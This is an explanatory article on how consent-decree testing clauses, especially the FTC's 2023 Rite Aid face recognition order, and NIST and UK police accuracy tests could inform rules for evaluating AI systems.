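# Testing requirements in consent decrees as a model for AI evaluation rules

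## What is a consent decree, and how can it order a company to test a system?

A consent decree is a settlement that a court enters as its own order. A company accused of breaking the law agrees to do or stop doing certain things, usually without admitting wrongdoing, and a judge signs the agreement. Breaking the agreement then means disobeying the court. Some US agencies can also settle a case by issuing the agreed terms as their own order, called a consent order. People often use "consent decree" for both.

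Many of these orders only tell a company to stop doing something. Others require it to measure how well an automated system works, have people check the system's outputs, or switch the system off. The best-known example is the 2023 order that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, obtained against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. It banned the chain from using face recognition for five years. *Consumer protection in the age of AI*, by Robinson, Graeden and colleagues, reports that the chain's system had falsely flagged many women and people of color as shoplifters.

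A testing clause is the part of an order that requires a company to measure how well a system works. Governments are now deciding whether and how to make AI developers test much more versatile systems, and testing clauses offer some practical experience of what happens when the law requires a company to test software.

### From investigation to order

An FTC case usually starts in private. In consumer protection matters, staff send the company a "civil investigative demand", which can require documents, testimony or written answers to questions (FTC, 2025). If the commissioners then have "reason to believe" that the company has broken the law, they can issue a complaint, which is a list of unproven charges.

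The company can settle or contest the case. If it contests the case, an administrative law judge, who works within the agency, holds a hearing similar to a trial. The losing side can appeal to the full Commission, and the company can then appeal to a federal appeals court.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) describes the FTC's settlement procedure. The company signs an agreement with a proposed order attached, normally before the FTC issues its complaint. The company accepts the FTC's jurisdiction and gives up its right to challenge the order in court, but the agreement can state that the company admits no violation. If the Commission provisionally accepts the agreement, it publishes the order, the complaint and an explanation, and usually takes public comments for 30 days. It can then withdraw its acceptance or make the order final. Unless the order sets another deadline, the company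 has 60 days to file a signed report describing in detail how it is complying.

An order reached by settlement has the same force as one that follows a full trial, and it can contain duties that a trial might never have produced. The basic statutory remedy is an order to "cease and desist", meaning to stop the unlawful practice, although the statute also refers to "affirmative relief", which covers duties to act. In a settlement the company accepts those duties voluntarily, so the FTC can secure a particular test without proving that the law already required it.

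The weakness of a testing clause is that courts treat it as a bargain between the parties. In *United States v. ITT Continental Baking Co.* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court described consent decrees and consent orders as part contract and part official command, and held that courts should interpret them basically as contracts. A judge starts from the text and can consider the circumstances in which the parties made the deal, as well as the complaint if the agreement allows it, but can't add a duty because it would serve the goals of the underlying law. FTC procedure also bars side understandings from changing the terms of an order. If the agency's lawyers and the company both assumed that "testing" meant testing in real stores, but nobody wrote that down, the agency may have trouble insisting on it later. Vague wording can even make an order unenforceable.

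### What breaking an order costs

A company that violates a final FTC order owes a civil penalty, a fine that doesn't require a criminal conviction. The maximum is $53,088 per violation, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Agencies normally raise such amounts every year for inflation. But in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, White House budget director Russell Vought (2026) told them to keep the 2025 levels because a government shutdown had left no inflation figure for October 2025, which the formula requires.

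The FTC can't impose a penalty on its own. Someone has to sue the company on the government's behalf, and a federal judge decides the amount. The judge can also order the company to comply.

How the court counts violations can matter more than the maximum penalty for each one. Under the statute, every day of a "continuing failure" to obey counts separately. In the bakery case, Continental Baking had agreed in 1962 not to acquire other bakeries for ten years, and then acquired some. The government asked for $1,000 a day for each purchase. The trial court treated each purchase as a single finished act and imposed $5,000 for each of the two violations it found. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, five votes to four. It reasoned that a single fine would be a "minor tax" on a profitable breach, that the harm lasted as long as the company kept the bakeries, and that the company could have ended it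 at any time by selling them.

That reasoning seems to fit well when a company keeps running a system without doing the tests it promised, since the risk continues and the company could end it by testing. At the current maximum, one year-long failure to test could cost up to about $19.4 million, which would hurt many retailers but be a small expense for the largest technology companies.

The total can be much higher if each affected customer counts as a violation. In *United States v. Reader's Digest Association Inc* (OpenJurist), the government sued a publisher in 1975 for breaking a consent order by distributing several million "simulated checks", and the trial court found the publisher liable. Under a testing clause, an untested system could count as one violation a day, one for each store, or one for each person it scans. The count may depend on how the parties wrote the clause.

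Court-entered decrees carry different penalties. The FTC can bypass its internal process and ask a federal court for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. If the two sides settle that lawsuit, the judge can enter the terms as a decree. The Justice Department, state governments and private plaintiffs can settle their own lawsuits in the same way. A company that disobeys the decree risks being held in contempt of court. There is no standard fine per violation, but the judge can impose fines that grow until the company complies, or make it compensate the people it harmed. In serious cases, a court can punish the defiance as a crime.

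A court can turn an agency order into a court order. The trial judge in the bakery case issued an injunction that repeated the FTC's order word for word, so any further breach would have violated both.

### Why the FTC regulates technology through settlements

The FTC's main legal tool is Section 5 of the FTC Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, which makes "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" unlawful. Some businesses, including banks and telephone carriers, are largely outside its reach. A practice is deceptive if it involves a claim, omission or other conduct that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. A practice is unfair if it meets all of these conditions:

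- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition don't outweigh the injury.

Both tests can apply to software, though neither mentions it. A vendor that advertises 99% accuracy without evidence may be deceiving its customers. A shop that uses an unreliable system to identify suspects may be treating its visitors unfairly, because they have no practical way to protect themselves from a false match.

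The FTC's work on technology began with privacy. Solove and Hartzog (2014) write in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* that the agency got involved in 1995, at the urging of Congress, and at first encouraged companies to regulate themselves. Companies wrote privacy policies, and the FTC took action when they broke them. This approach didn't cover companies that made no promises. Over time the agency also brought cases based on unfairness, which doesn't depend on a promise.

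Solove and Hartzog counted just over 170 privacy complaints brought by the FTC from 1997 to early 2014, only about ten a year, and nearly all of the cases ended in settlements. GAO's *Internet Privacy* (2019), an audit for Congress, lists 101 internet privacy actions in the decade to mid-2018, nearly all of them also settled. The FTC imposed no civil penalty in most of these actions, because it had no authority to do so for those violations.

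A company that breaks Section 5 for the first time generally faces no civil penalty, with exceptions such as knowingly violating an FTC rule or breaking certain specialized laws, like the one on children's online privacy. The FTC also used to ask courts to make companies repay consumers under its power to seek injunctions, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in its 2021 *AMG* decision, according to Mondaq's *Show Me the Money*. The FTC can still seek repayment by another route, but after an agency order it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, a standard that sloppy testing may not meet.

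Both the agency and the company have reasons to settle. The agency often gains the most from a first case by obtaining an order, because the order makes a second offense expensive. The company avoids a trial, admits nothing and often pays nothing.

Writing general rules is harder than reaching settlements. To make a rule about unfair or deceptive practices, the FTC has to define the practice specifically, have reason to believe that it is "prevalent", and offer hearings with limited rights to cross-examine witnesses. FTC staff told the GAO that these procedures add time and complexity compared with ordinary federal rulemaking. Szoka (2014) says the agency stopped using this power after Congress added procedural requirements in 1980. The FTC has since resumed using it, including for a 2024 rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, but settlements are still quicker.

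### An order binds one company, a rule binds everyone

A consent order applies to a company that agreed to it after the government accused the company of wrongdoing, while a rule applies in advance to everyone it covers, whether or not they have agreed to it or done anything wrong.

If the FTC wins a contested case and issues a final order against a practice, it can seek civil penalties from other companies that knowingly do the same thing. A 1994 amendment excludes consent orders from this power. So if the FTC settles with one retailer over untested face recognition, it can't use that settlement to seek civil penalties from a competitor.

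Settlements may still influence companies that never signed them. Solove and Hartzog argue that privacy lawyers study them closely and that together they work much like a body of judge-made law. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law"*, disputes this for the FTC's data security settlements because the process behind them differs so much from ordinary litigation. A careful company may well copy a testing clause from another company's settlement, but careless companies, which presumably need testing most, have no legal duty to do so.

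Most internet industry representatives the GAO interviewed about privacy oversight preferred case-by-case enforcement because they considered it flexible and worried that regulations would hinder innovation. Consumer advocates and most of the former commissioners it interviewed wanted rules. The same disagreement arises over AI. An evaluation mandate, meaning a legal duty to test AI models before or after release, would be a rule. Whoever writes it would have to describe the required tests before knowing which company will fail or how, whereas the drafters of a consent order usually have a specific system and an alleged failure to address.

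### What there is to measure

Suppose a shop uses face recognition to spot people on a list of known shoplifters. The system compares each visitor's face with the photos on the list and produces a similarity score from 0 to 100. The shop chooses a threshold, and the system reports a match when the score is above it.

Now suppose that 1,010 people walk in, and 10 of them really are on the list. The results at two possible thresholds might look like this:

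| Threshold | Listed people flagged | Other people flagged | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 9 of 10 | 50 of 1,000 | 10% | 5% |
| 90 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 1,000 | 40% | 1% |

The false positive rate is the share of people not on the list whom the system wrongly flags. The false negative rate is the share of people on the list whom it misses. Raising the threshold reduces false positives and increases false negatives. The software is the same in both rows, so a test result means little unless the tester also reports the threshold.

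At a threshold of 80, the system has a 5% false positive rate, but 50 of its 59 alerts point at innocent people because innocent visitors vastly outnumber listed ones. A laboratory test on equal numbers of matching and non-matching faces would find the same two error rates but would not show that most alerts in the shop are wrong.

A clause that requires only "accuracy" is even worse. The system classifies 95% of visitors correctly at a threshold of 80 and 98.6% at a threshold of 90, but a useless system that never flagged anyone would classify 99% correctly.

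All of this assumes a system with one job and a clear right answer. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many different tasks, and companies build it into many products. The same model might summarize a medical record, write software and draft a contract, and much of that work has no clear right answer. Error rates are still useful for some narrower questions. For instance, if a developer wants its model to refuse dangerous requests, a tester can count how many dangerous requests it answers and how many harmless ones it refuses, though somebody still has to decide which requests count as dangerous.

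## What did the Rite Aid order require, and was it ever put to work?

From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of its pharmacies to look for suspected shoplifters and other people it wanted to keep out. In December 2023 the FTC (2023) sued the company in a Pennsylvania federal court and filed a proposed settlement the same day, so the FTC never had to prove its allegations at trial. Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations, according to The HIPAA Journal's *FTC Prohibits Rite Aid from Using Facial Technology System for Surveillance*, and called the system a pilot in a limited number of stores. But Dastin (2020), in *Rite Aid deployed facial recognition systems in hundreds of U.S. stores*, had reported for Reuters that the company added the technology to 200 stores over about eight years.

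### How the system worked

According to the FTC, Rite Aid kept a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of "persons of interest". When a visitor's match score passed the threshold Rite Aid had chosen with its software vendors, store employees got a phone alert with the visitor's photo, the matching watchlist photo and an instruction. For most people on the list, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. The alerts generally left out the score, so employees couldn't tell a strong match from one that had barely passed.

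Many of the photos were poor. Employees took them from security video or with their phones, and sometimes photographed a driver's license or a video screen. Rite Aid had written standards for the photos, such as even lighting and no glasses, but regularly ignored them. It trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and generally kept the photos indefinitely. One executive complained to a vendor that a photo added that day had already caused "dozens of false alerts".

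A long watchlist causes false alerts even when the software is good, because the software compares each visitor with everyone on the list. Suppose the chance of mistaking an innocent visitor for any given person on the list is one in a million. With 20,000 people on the list, about 2% of innocent visitors would set off an alert.

Many of Rite Aid's alerts were implausible. In one five-day period, a single photo produced over 900 alerts in more than 130 stores across the country. Employees in the Bronx added another photo in May 2020, and by July it had produced over 1,000 alerts, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees also stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. At another store, they called the police about a Black woman and asked her to leave after an alert for a photo they later described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair".

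### Nobody had measured the error rate

The FTC's complaint contains no false positive rate for the system, apparently because nobody had measured one. Employees recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020 but recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts.

The FTC therefore relied partly on where alerts occurred. It counted over 5,000 alerts in stores more than 100 miles from the store that had added the photo. Shoplifters can travel, so some of those alerts may have been correct. Its better evidence was over 2,000 alerts that each came so close in time to an alert for the same person in a distant city that one person could hardly have caused both.

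The evidence on race is also indirect. When the FTC announced the case, it said the system was more likely to produce false positives in stores in communities where Black or Asian people are the largest single group than in those where White people are. Its complaint made the narrower claim that alerts in those stores were significantly more likely to have low scores, and that low-scoring alerts were more likely to be wrong. Alerts for listed people with typically feminine names were also significantly more likely to have low scores. This is a good reason to suspect bias, but it isn't a comparison of error rates, and Rite Aid had never made one.

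The FTC had firmer numbers on where Rite Aid used face recognition. About 80% of the chain's stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where they were not. Even a system with the same error rates for everyone would have exposed Black, Asian and Latino shoppers to more than their share of false accusations.

Rite Aid had several chances to find out how accurate the system was. It didn't ask its first vendor for any test results, although the vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. It then tried the system in a few stores without counting the false alerts, and expanded it anyway. An internal presentation in favor of the expansion listed one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". When Rite Aid later switched to a second vendor, it again didn't ask for evidence of accuracy.

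### What Rite Aid agreed to do

The five-year ban covered face recognition for security or surveillance in Rite Aid's stores and online. Within 45 days, the company also had to delete the photos and videos it had used in the system, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them. Within 60 days, it had to identify everyone else who had received the images and tell them to delete their copies.

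The testing clause applied only if Rite Aid used an "automated biometric security or surveillance system". *FTC Settles with Rite Aid over Facial Recognition*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, defines this as a machine-based system that uses biometric information about individual consumers for security or surveillance. Face recognition would come under the clause once the ban ended. A system that recognized people by their voices, for example, would presumably have come under it immediately.

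Before switching on such a system, Rite Aid would have had to assess its risks in writing. Zweifel-Keegan, in *Biased AI systems face the music*, gives the most detailed account of what the assessment had to cover. It included:

- the harm that wrong outputs could do to consumers
- records of accuracy testing
- how developers had built the algorithms, and whether their methods made errors or bias more likely
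- the demographics of the areas around the stores
- how much training the operators had received
- whether consumers could avoid the system and still use the store.

The company also had to test accuracy before deployment and at least once a year afterwards. The order, as quoted by Baker Botts, required the annual tests to take place "under conditions that materially replicate" those in which the system runs. This operational testing would have ruled out relying on a vendor's results from sharp, well-lit photos. A realistic test for Rite Aid would have needed blurry images, night-time lighting and a watchlist of tens of thousands of entries.

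Rite Aid also had to investigate where errors came from. Possible sources included the training data, hardware, software, the photos the system compares, and differences between training conditions and conditions in the stores. Knowing the source would have helped the company correct problems, since a bad camera and a biased algorithm have to be fixed in very different ways.

The order required tests for statistically significant bias by race, ethnicity, gender, sex, age or disability, alone or in combination. Combinations matter because a system can have tolerable average error rates for women and for Black people and still make too many errors on Black women.

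Under the "statistically significant" standard, though, a company that wanted to find no bias could test very few people, unless some other part of the order set a minimum. Statistical significance describes how confident a tester can be that a difference isn't due to chance, and small tests rarely give much confidence. Suppose a company tests 100 innocent people from each of two groups, and the system wrongly flags five in one group and one in the other. By the usual standard, that fivefold difference isn't significant. If the company tests 1,000 from each group and the system wrongly flags 50 and 10, the same fivefold difference is highly significant.

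According to Baker Botts, Rite Aid could not deploy a system without "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that it was accurate. Once a system was running, the company had to record wrong outputs and what employees did because of them. It also had to train operators every year and enforce written standards for photo quality.

Rite Aid would also have had to post clear signs about the system and, with some exceptions for safety, notify people in writing when it added them to a watchlist or took action against them because of a match. It would have had seven days to confirm receipt of a complaint and 30 days to send a substantive reply, according to Perkins Coie's *FTC Signals Tough Line in First AI Discrimination Case Under Section 5* (2024). Besides helping customers, these duties could have improved the accuracy data, because people know when a system has mistaken them for somebody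 else and have good reason to report it.

If Rite Aid couldn't control the risks, it had to stop using the system. The CEO had to certify every year that the company was following the order, which was to last 20 years.

The FTC did not fine Rite Aid, as Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) notes. That is normal for a first violation of Section 5, but the FTC also accused Rite Aid of breaking an earlier order. The agency treated that breach as a further unfair practice and asked the court for an injunction rather than a civil penalty, perhaps because Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy two months earlier.

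### Who had to run the tests

Almost all of the work fell to Rite Aid:

| Task | When | Who had to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Written risk assessment | Before deployment | Rite Aid |
| Tests for accuracy and bias | Before deployment, then at least yearly | Rite Aid |
| Record of wrong outputs | While the system runs | Rite Aid |
| Replies to complaints | Within 30 days | Rite Aid |
| Shutdown | If risks can't be controlled | Rite Aid |
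| Assessment of information security | At the start, then every two years | Outside professional |
| Certification of compliance | Yearly | Rite Aid's CEO |

The FTC's announcement mentions independent assessments only for the information security program, a separate set of duties to protect personal data. Perkins Coie confirms that the order appointed no independent assessor for the biometric program, although the FTC typically appoints one when it orders a security or privacy program. Winters (2024), in *FTC’s Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*, praises the order for requiring "independent third-party assessments" but doesn't mention that they didn't cover accuracy.

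Rite Aid could presumably have paid a laboratory to run the tests, but it would have chosen the laboratory, and it could have used its own staff instead. National Law Review's *FTC Settlement with Rite Aid Mandates AI System Assessment* counts about 40 technical requirements in the assessment, including one that the company designate qualified employees to take responsibility for the system.

The FTC kept some ability to check Rite Aid's testing. Mayer Brown lists the materials behind the risk assessment among the records that Rite Aid had to keep, and DLA Piper's *Ensuring ethical AI* (2024) mentions provisions for the agency to monitor compliance. So FTC staff could have asked for the test results and looked for obvious tricks, such as a tiny sample. But they would have been checking the company's paperwork, and only if they decided to request it.

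It's also unclear what counted as failing a test. Perkins Coie calls the program "process-based", meaning that it mostly prescribes steps to take and documents to keep. None of the law firms' summaries mentions a maximum false positive rate. Omitting a maximum has advantages, because the FTC didn't know which system Rite Aid might buy in 2029, and a number that was demanding in 2023 could be far too lax by then. But it also leaves a lot of room for disagreement about whether a system has failed.

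DLA Piper and the FTC describe the shutdown duty differently. According to DLA Piper, it applied if Rite Aid was "unable to effectively mitigate" the risks it found. In a post for businesses, the FTC gave a stricter version, in which the company had to shut the system down if it had reason to believe that inaccuracies contributed to a risk of harm. Taken literally, the FTC's version would forbid almost any use of face recognition to throw people out of stores, since every system makes some mistakes. DLA Piper's version would let the company continue as long as it could argue that its safeguards worked. Under either version, Rite Aid would have made the first decision using its own tests, and careless testing would have given it fewer reasons to stop.

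### The order that was already in force

Rite Aid was already under an FTC order when it first installed this technology. Between 2006 and 2008, television stations and other media found pharmacy labels and job applications with readable personal information in open dumpsters behind Rite Aid pharmacies in at least seven cities. The FTC accused the company of failing to protect the information despite promising to. Rite Aid settled in 2010 without admitting a violation.

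The 2010 order, which the FTC attached to its later complaint, required a "comprehensive information security program". Rite Aid had to document the program, test or monitor its main safeguards regularly, and choose vendors that could protect personal information. A qualified independent professional had to assess the program after the first year and then every two years for 20 years.

This was a kind of testing clause, and on paper its check was stronger than the one Rite Aid later accepted for face recognition. The order even counted "a biometric record" as personal information. But its drafters were thinking about leaks, so it required Rite Aid to keep customers' data safe, not to find out whether software was flagging the right people. Rite Aid began using face recognition about two years later.

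The FTC alleges that Rite Aid had been breaking the security requirements since at least 2017. In that period the company gave personal information to more than 420 vendors. It often vetted them in phone calls or meetings, without getting written answers or supporting documents. It also often left most of the eight questions on its own assessment form blank. Many of its contracts contained few or no security requirements.

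The outside assessors noticed some of this. By January 2020, PricewaterhouseCoopers had told Rite Aid that it wasn't consistently reassessing its vendors. Two years later another firm, Protiviti, reported the same problem, along with missing risk assessments and weak contracts. But the order required Rite Aid to send only the first assessment to the FTC. The company kept the later ones and had to hand them over only if the agency asked. The FTC might therefore not hear for years about a violation that an assessor had found and properly reported.

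Mayer Brown writes that the FTC opened an investigation into Rite Aid's compliance in 2020, ten years after the order, and sent further requests about vendors in 2022. Reuters published its report on the cameras in July 2020. The report may have prompted the investigation, but the timing doesn't prove it. The report's effect on Rite Aid is clearer if the FTC is right in alleging that the company stopped using face recognition only after learning that press coverage was imminent. Rite Aid said only that it had stopped before the FTC began investigating its use of the technology.

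Journalists seem to have uncovered Rite Aid's use of face recognition after ten years under an FTC order had failed to do so. According to Gizmodo, Reuters visited all 75 Rite Aid stores in Manhattan and central Los Angeles and found face recognition systems in 33. Reporters could do this because cameras are visible, but they would have had a much harder time learning the system's false positive rate.

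### The stores closed before the ban ended

According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation* (2024), a federal judge entered the settlement on February 26, 2024, and the agency replaced the 2010 order with the new terms on March 5. The five-year ban would therefore have ended in early 2029.

Rite Aid didn't last that long. It came out of bankruptcy in September 2024 with less debt and about 500 fewer stores, then filed again in May 2025. *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business* (Bacon, 2025) reported in October 2025 that the last 89 stores had closed, about 19 months after the new order took effect.

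The testing clause therefore never applied to face recognition in Rite Aid's stores, because using it there was illegal for as long as the stores existed. The clause would have applied if the company had installed another kind of biometric surveillance. There seems to be no public evidence that it did, or that anybody ran a test under the order. That isn't conclusive, since companies usually send compliance reports to the FTC without publishing them. Still, a chain that was selling or closing all its stores had little reason to buy a new surveillance system.

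Other parts of the order also applied during those months, including the duties to delete images and protect personal data. In June 2024, three months after the new terms took effect, Rite Aid discovered that someone had impersonated an employee and broken into its business systems, according to the court's order in *Bianucci et al v. Rite Aid Corporation*. Bloomberg Law's *Rite Aid $6.8 Million Data Breach Settlement Gets Final Nod* (2025) reports that the company settled the resulting lawsuit, which covered 2.2 million people, for $6.8 million. The break-in doesn't prove that Rite Aid violated the order, since even well-run security programs sometimes fail.

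The Rite Aid testing clause, the best known in US enforcement, is a useful drafting example, but it offers no evidence about whether such clauses make systems more accurate. Nobody knows whether Rite Aid would have tested honestly in 2029, or whether the FTC would have noticed if it hadn't.

### A baseline for other companies?

Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, wanted the order to influence companies far beyond Rite Aid. In a statement quoted in Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus*, he called it "a baseline for what a comprehensive algorithmic fairness program should look like". He also said in the statement that software that screens résumés, targets advertising or sets prices poses similar problems. At a conference two months later, he warned companies whose algorithms might substantially injure people to study the settlement, because the FTC would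 be "very interested in applying it", according to State of the Net's *Fireside Chat with FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya* (2024).

Bedoya also seems to have noticed the gap in who checks the tests. He warned in the statement that companies that break the law with such systems in future "should be ready to accept the appointment of an independent assessor". The Rite Aid terms therefore look like a minimum that later orders would add to.

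Some critics think testing is the wrong remedy for this kind of surveillance. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that Rite Aid's program would have been wrong even if completely accurate, because scanning everyone who enters a store treats them all as suspects. It wants laws that require companies to get people's consent before scanning their faces. Commissioner Bedoya partly agreed. In a passage quoted in Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*, he wrote that "there are some decisions that should not be automated at all" and urged legislators to pass stronger protections. Testing can show that a system wrongly flags 1% of visitors, but it can't settle whether a store should scan them at all.

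The FTC may no longer want to use the order as a model. *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* reports that the agency has announced it will stop pursuing disparate-impact claims, a change opposed by the paper's publisher, the advocacy group Free Press. Such claims challenge practices that look neutral but have discriminatory effects, the kind Rite Aid's bias tests were supposed to find. The FTC could still require companies to test for overall accuracy, but it now seems unlikely to ask for the rest of Bedoya's baseline.

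## What does NIST's testing of face recognition vendors show, and what does it miss?

Rite Aid never asked its vendors for accuracy results, although the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, was already testing many companies' face recognition software and publishing the scores. NIST's program is a form of vendor testing, in which an outside laboratory runs the tests but developers decide whether to submit their algorithms. NIST used to call the program the Face Recognition Vendor Test and now calls it the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation.

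### How NIST tests an algorithm

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, describe the procedure:

1. The developer signs an agreement and sends NIST its software, already trained.
2. NIST runs the software on some sample images to check that it gives the same output as on the developer's own computers.
3. NIST measures how fast the software is and stops if it is too slow.
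4. NIST runs the full evaluation on its own photos, which it doesn't give to developers.
5. NIST publishes a report, and updates it whenever another algorithm completes the test.

Several rules make cheating harder. A developer can normally submit an algorithm only once every four months, partly to limit how far it can tune its software to the test. The software can't learn from the test photos or contact other computers. If NIST catches it trying to contact one, NIST stops all tests of that developer's software and deletes the reports on it. Rite Aid's order had no comparable protections, since the company could design and run its own accuracy tests.

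NIST runs two main kinds of test. A one-to-one test checks whether two photos show the same person, as an automatic passport gate does. A one-to-many test searches for a person in a collection of photos, called a gallery. Rite Aid's system did one-to-many searches, with its watchlist as the gallery.

NIST sets a separate threshold for each algorithm so that all of them have the same overall false positive rate, then compares how many true matches they miss. Otherwise, an algorithm could look good at finding matches simply because its threshold was low. In one set of one-to-one tests on NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, the fixed rate is one false match in 100,000 comparisons of different people. Fixing the rate makes the ranking fair, but a store that buys the software has to find a suitable threshold for itself.

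The best algorithms now make very few errors in these tests. In July 2024, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of true matches in a one-to-many test at a fixed false positive rate, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In August 2026, the French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced "top performance" in the latest one-to-many tests, which use a gallery of 12 million people.

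An algorithm's rank also depends on the photos used in the test. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that Entrust placed 178th at matching border photos to visa photos in the one-to-one results of January 2026, up from 289th with its previous version. The same algorithm placed 131st in a category that used photos from border kiosks. A vendor can therefore advertise its best rank, and a buyer needs to know which photos produced it.

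### The 2019 study of demographic differences

NIST's best-known study of face recognition, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), measured how error rates varied with race or country of birth, sex and age. NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.3 million images of 8.5 million people, according to Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT*. The images came from four US government collections: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa photos and photos of people entering the country.

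In the one-to-one tests, many algorithms wrongly matched photos of Asian and Black people 10 to 100 times as often as photos of White people. The one-to-many tests used only 1.6 million mugshots from an FBI database, and false positive rates were higher for African American women. But Price (2019) reports in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* that this wasn't true of every algorithm, and that the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate. In their own summary, reproduced by Explore AI Ethics (2019), the researchers say that some highly accurate one-to-many algorithms had no detectable differences in false positives, and they advise anyone who runs a system to know their own algorithm.

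The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, argued that the errors were mostly rare for every group. It pointed out that only four of the 116 algorithms in the mugshot tests had a false match rate above 1% for any demographic group. This is somewhat reassuring for one-to-one uses such as unlocking a phone, but much less so for long watchlists like Rite Aid's, where even a tiny error rate adds up over many comparisons.

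In 2022, NIST published a report on ways to summarize demographic differences, and in March 2025 it updated a table that compares one-to-one algorithms across 50 groups, defined by region of birth, age and sex. NIST explains that missed matches depend heavily on photo quality. Poor lighting, for example, can make a system miss more people with dark skin. But false positives differ between groups even when the photos are excellent, because some algorithms give systematically higher similarity scores to different people from the same group. One possible cause is that the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from that group.

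A store therefore can't expect better cameras to remove the kind of bias that leads to false accusations. NIST also warns that these differences can grow in one-to-many searches when both the gallery and the people being searched for include the affected group. But some one-to-many algorithms work differently from one-to-one algorithms, so testers have to measure their bias separately.

### What changes between the laboratory and the store

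In its announcement, IDEMIA described NIST's one-to-many benchmark as "operationally relevant". That is reasonable for an agency that searches a huge database of good photos, but less so for a shop, where the software, photos, settings and people can all differ from those in the test.

The software that police use may not be the version NIST tested. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, a 2019 report on one-to-many searches, describes the algorithms as prototypes from the research laboratories of mostly commercial suppliers. A vendor may sell an older or faster version, or change the product after the test. The Virginia State Police's *2022 Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report* (2024) says the agency's system updated its algorithm automatically during routine maintenance. The report cites NIST's tests as quality assurance but links to the one-to-one results, even though police usually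 search for a face among many.

Another difference is that many of NIST's photos show people facing a camera at a border or in a police station, while shoppers walk past cameras on the ceiling. NIST's *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* tested 36 algorithms on video of people who weren't posing and found the task much harder than matching portraits. Developers submitted those algorithms in 2015, so the error rates are out of date, but some of the difficulty remains.

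NIST began a video test in 2024 that comes much closer to conditions in a store. *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) lists crowded spaces, cameras mounted high up, blurry footage and crime scenes such as convenience stores. According to NIST slides, one goal was to find out whether users can set a threshold that produces the false positive rate they want, which would be very useful to a retailer. NIST planned to publish a report by early 2025, but its web page for the test still doesn't list one.

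The buyer decides almost everything else, including the threshold, the people and photos on the watchlist, and what employees do after an alert. Two stores could install the same software with an excellent NIST score, and one could ask employees to take another look while the other told them to call the police.

### What tests of police systems found

The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police have tried to fill some of these gaps. They already knew from NIST's results that their NEC algorithm was good, but they wanted to know how it performed in their own operations (Science & Technology in Policing, *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, 2023). They worked with the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's counterpart to NIST. The laboratory's report covered live cameras, searches of stored images and photos that officers took on their phones (National Physical Laboratory,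 2023).

For live cameras, the results depended heavily on the threshold, a setting the police could change. At 0.6 or above, the system produced very few false positives and no statistically significant differences by race, age or gender, as the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy noted. At 0.58 and 0.56, false positives were more common and the racial imbalance was statistically significant, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

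The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) kept the data and has used it to test other vendors' software. In 2022, 401 actors and police cadets walked past the cameras, usually ten times each, during five real police deployments in London and Cardiff. An estimated 132,000 members of the public also walked past. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) replayed the video through Corsight's software with a watchlist of about 180,000 police photos. It then estimated the results for shorter lists by assuming that a list one-tenth as long would cause about one-tenth as many false alerts.

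At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the software recognized 89% of the volunteers who were on the list. With 18,000 photos on the list, it would wrongly flag about one in 5,700 people who weren't on it. But a single laboratory score can't show how much the recognition rate varies between deployments. The rate was 84% on one July day in Oxford Street and 91% on the same street a week later. Across all five deployments, it varied slightly more than it did between demographic groups, although some of the variation across deployments arose because different volunteers took part each day.

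NPL had thin evidence for calling the software "equitable" at this threshold. It did so because it found no statistically significant differences between groups, but the software produced only seven false alerts at a threshold of 55, involving three volunteers, and NPL says that this is too few to reveal a difference in false positives. At a threshold of 40, where false alerts were more common, the software wrongly flagged Black women 10.2% of the time and White women 0.2% of the time. These figures are for the full list of 180,000, far longer than any the police had used, but they suggest that a larger test might have found a difference at 55 too.

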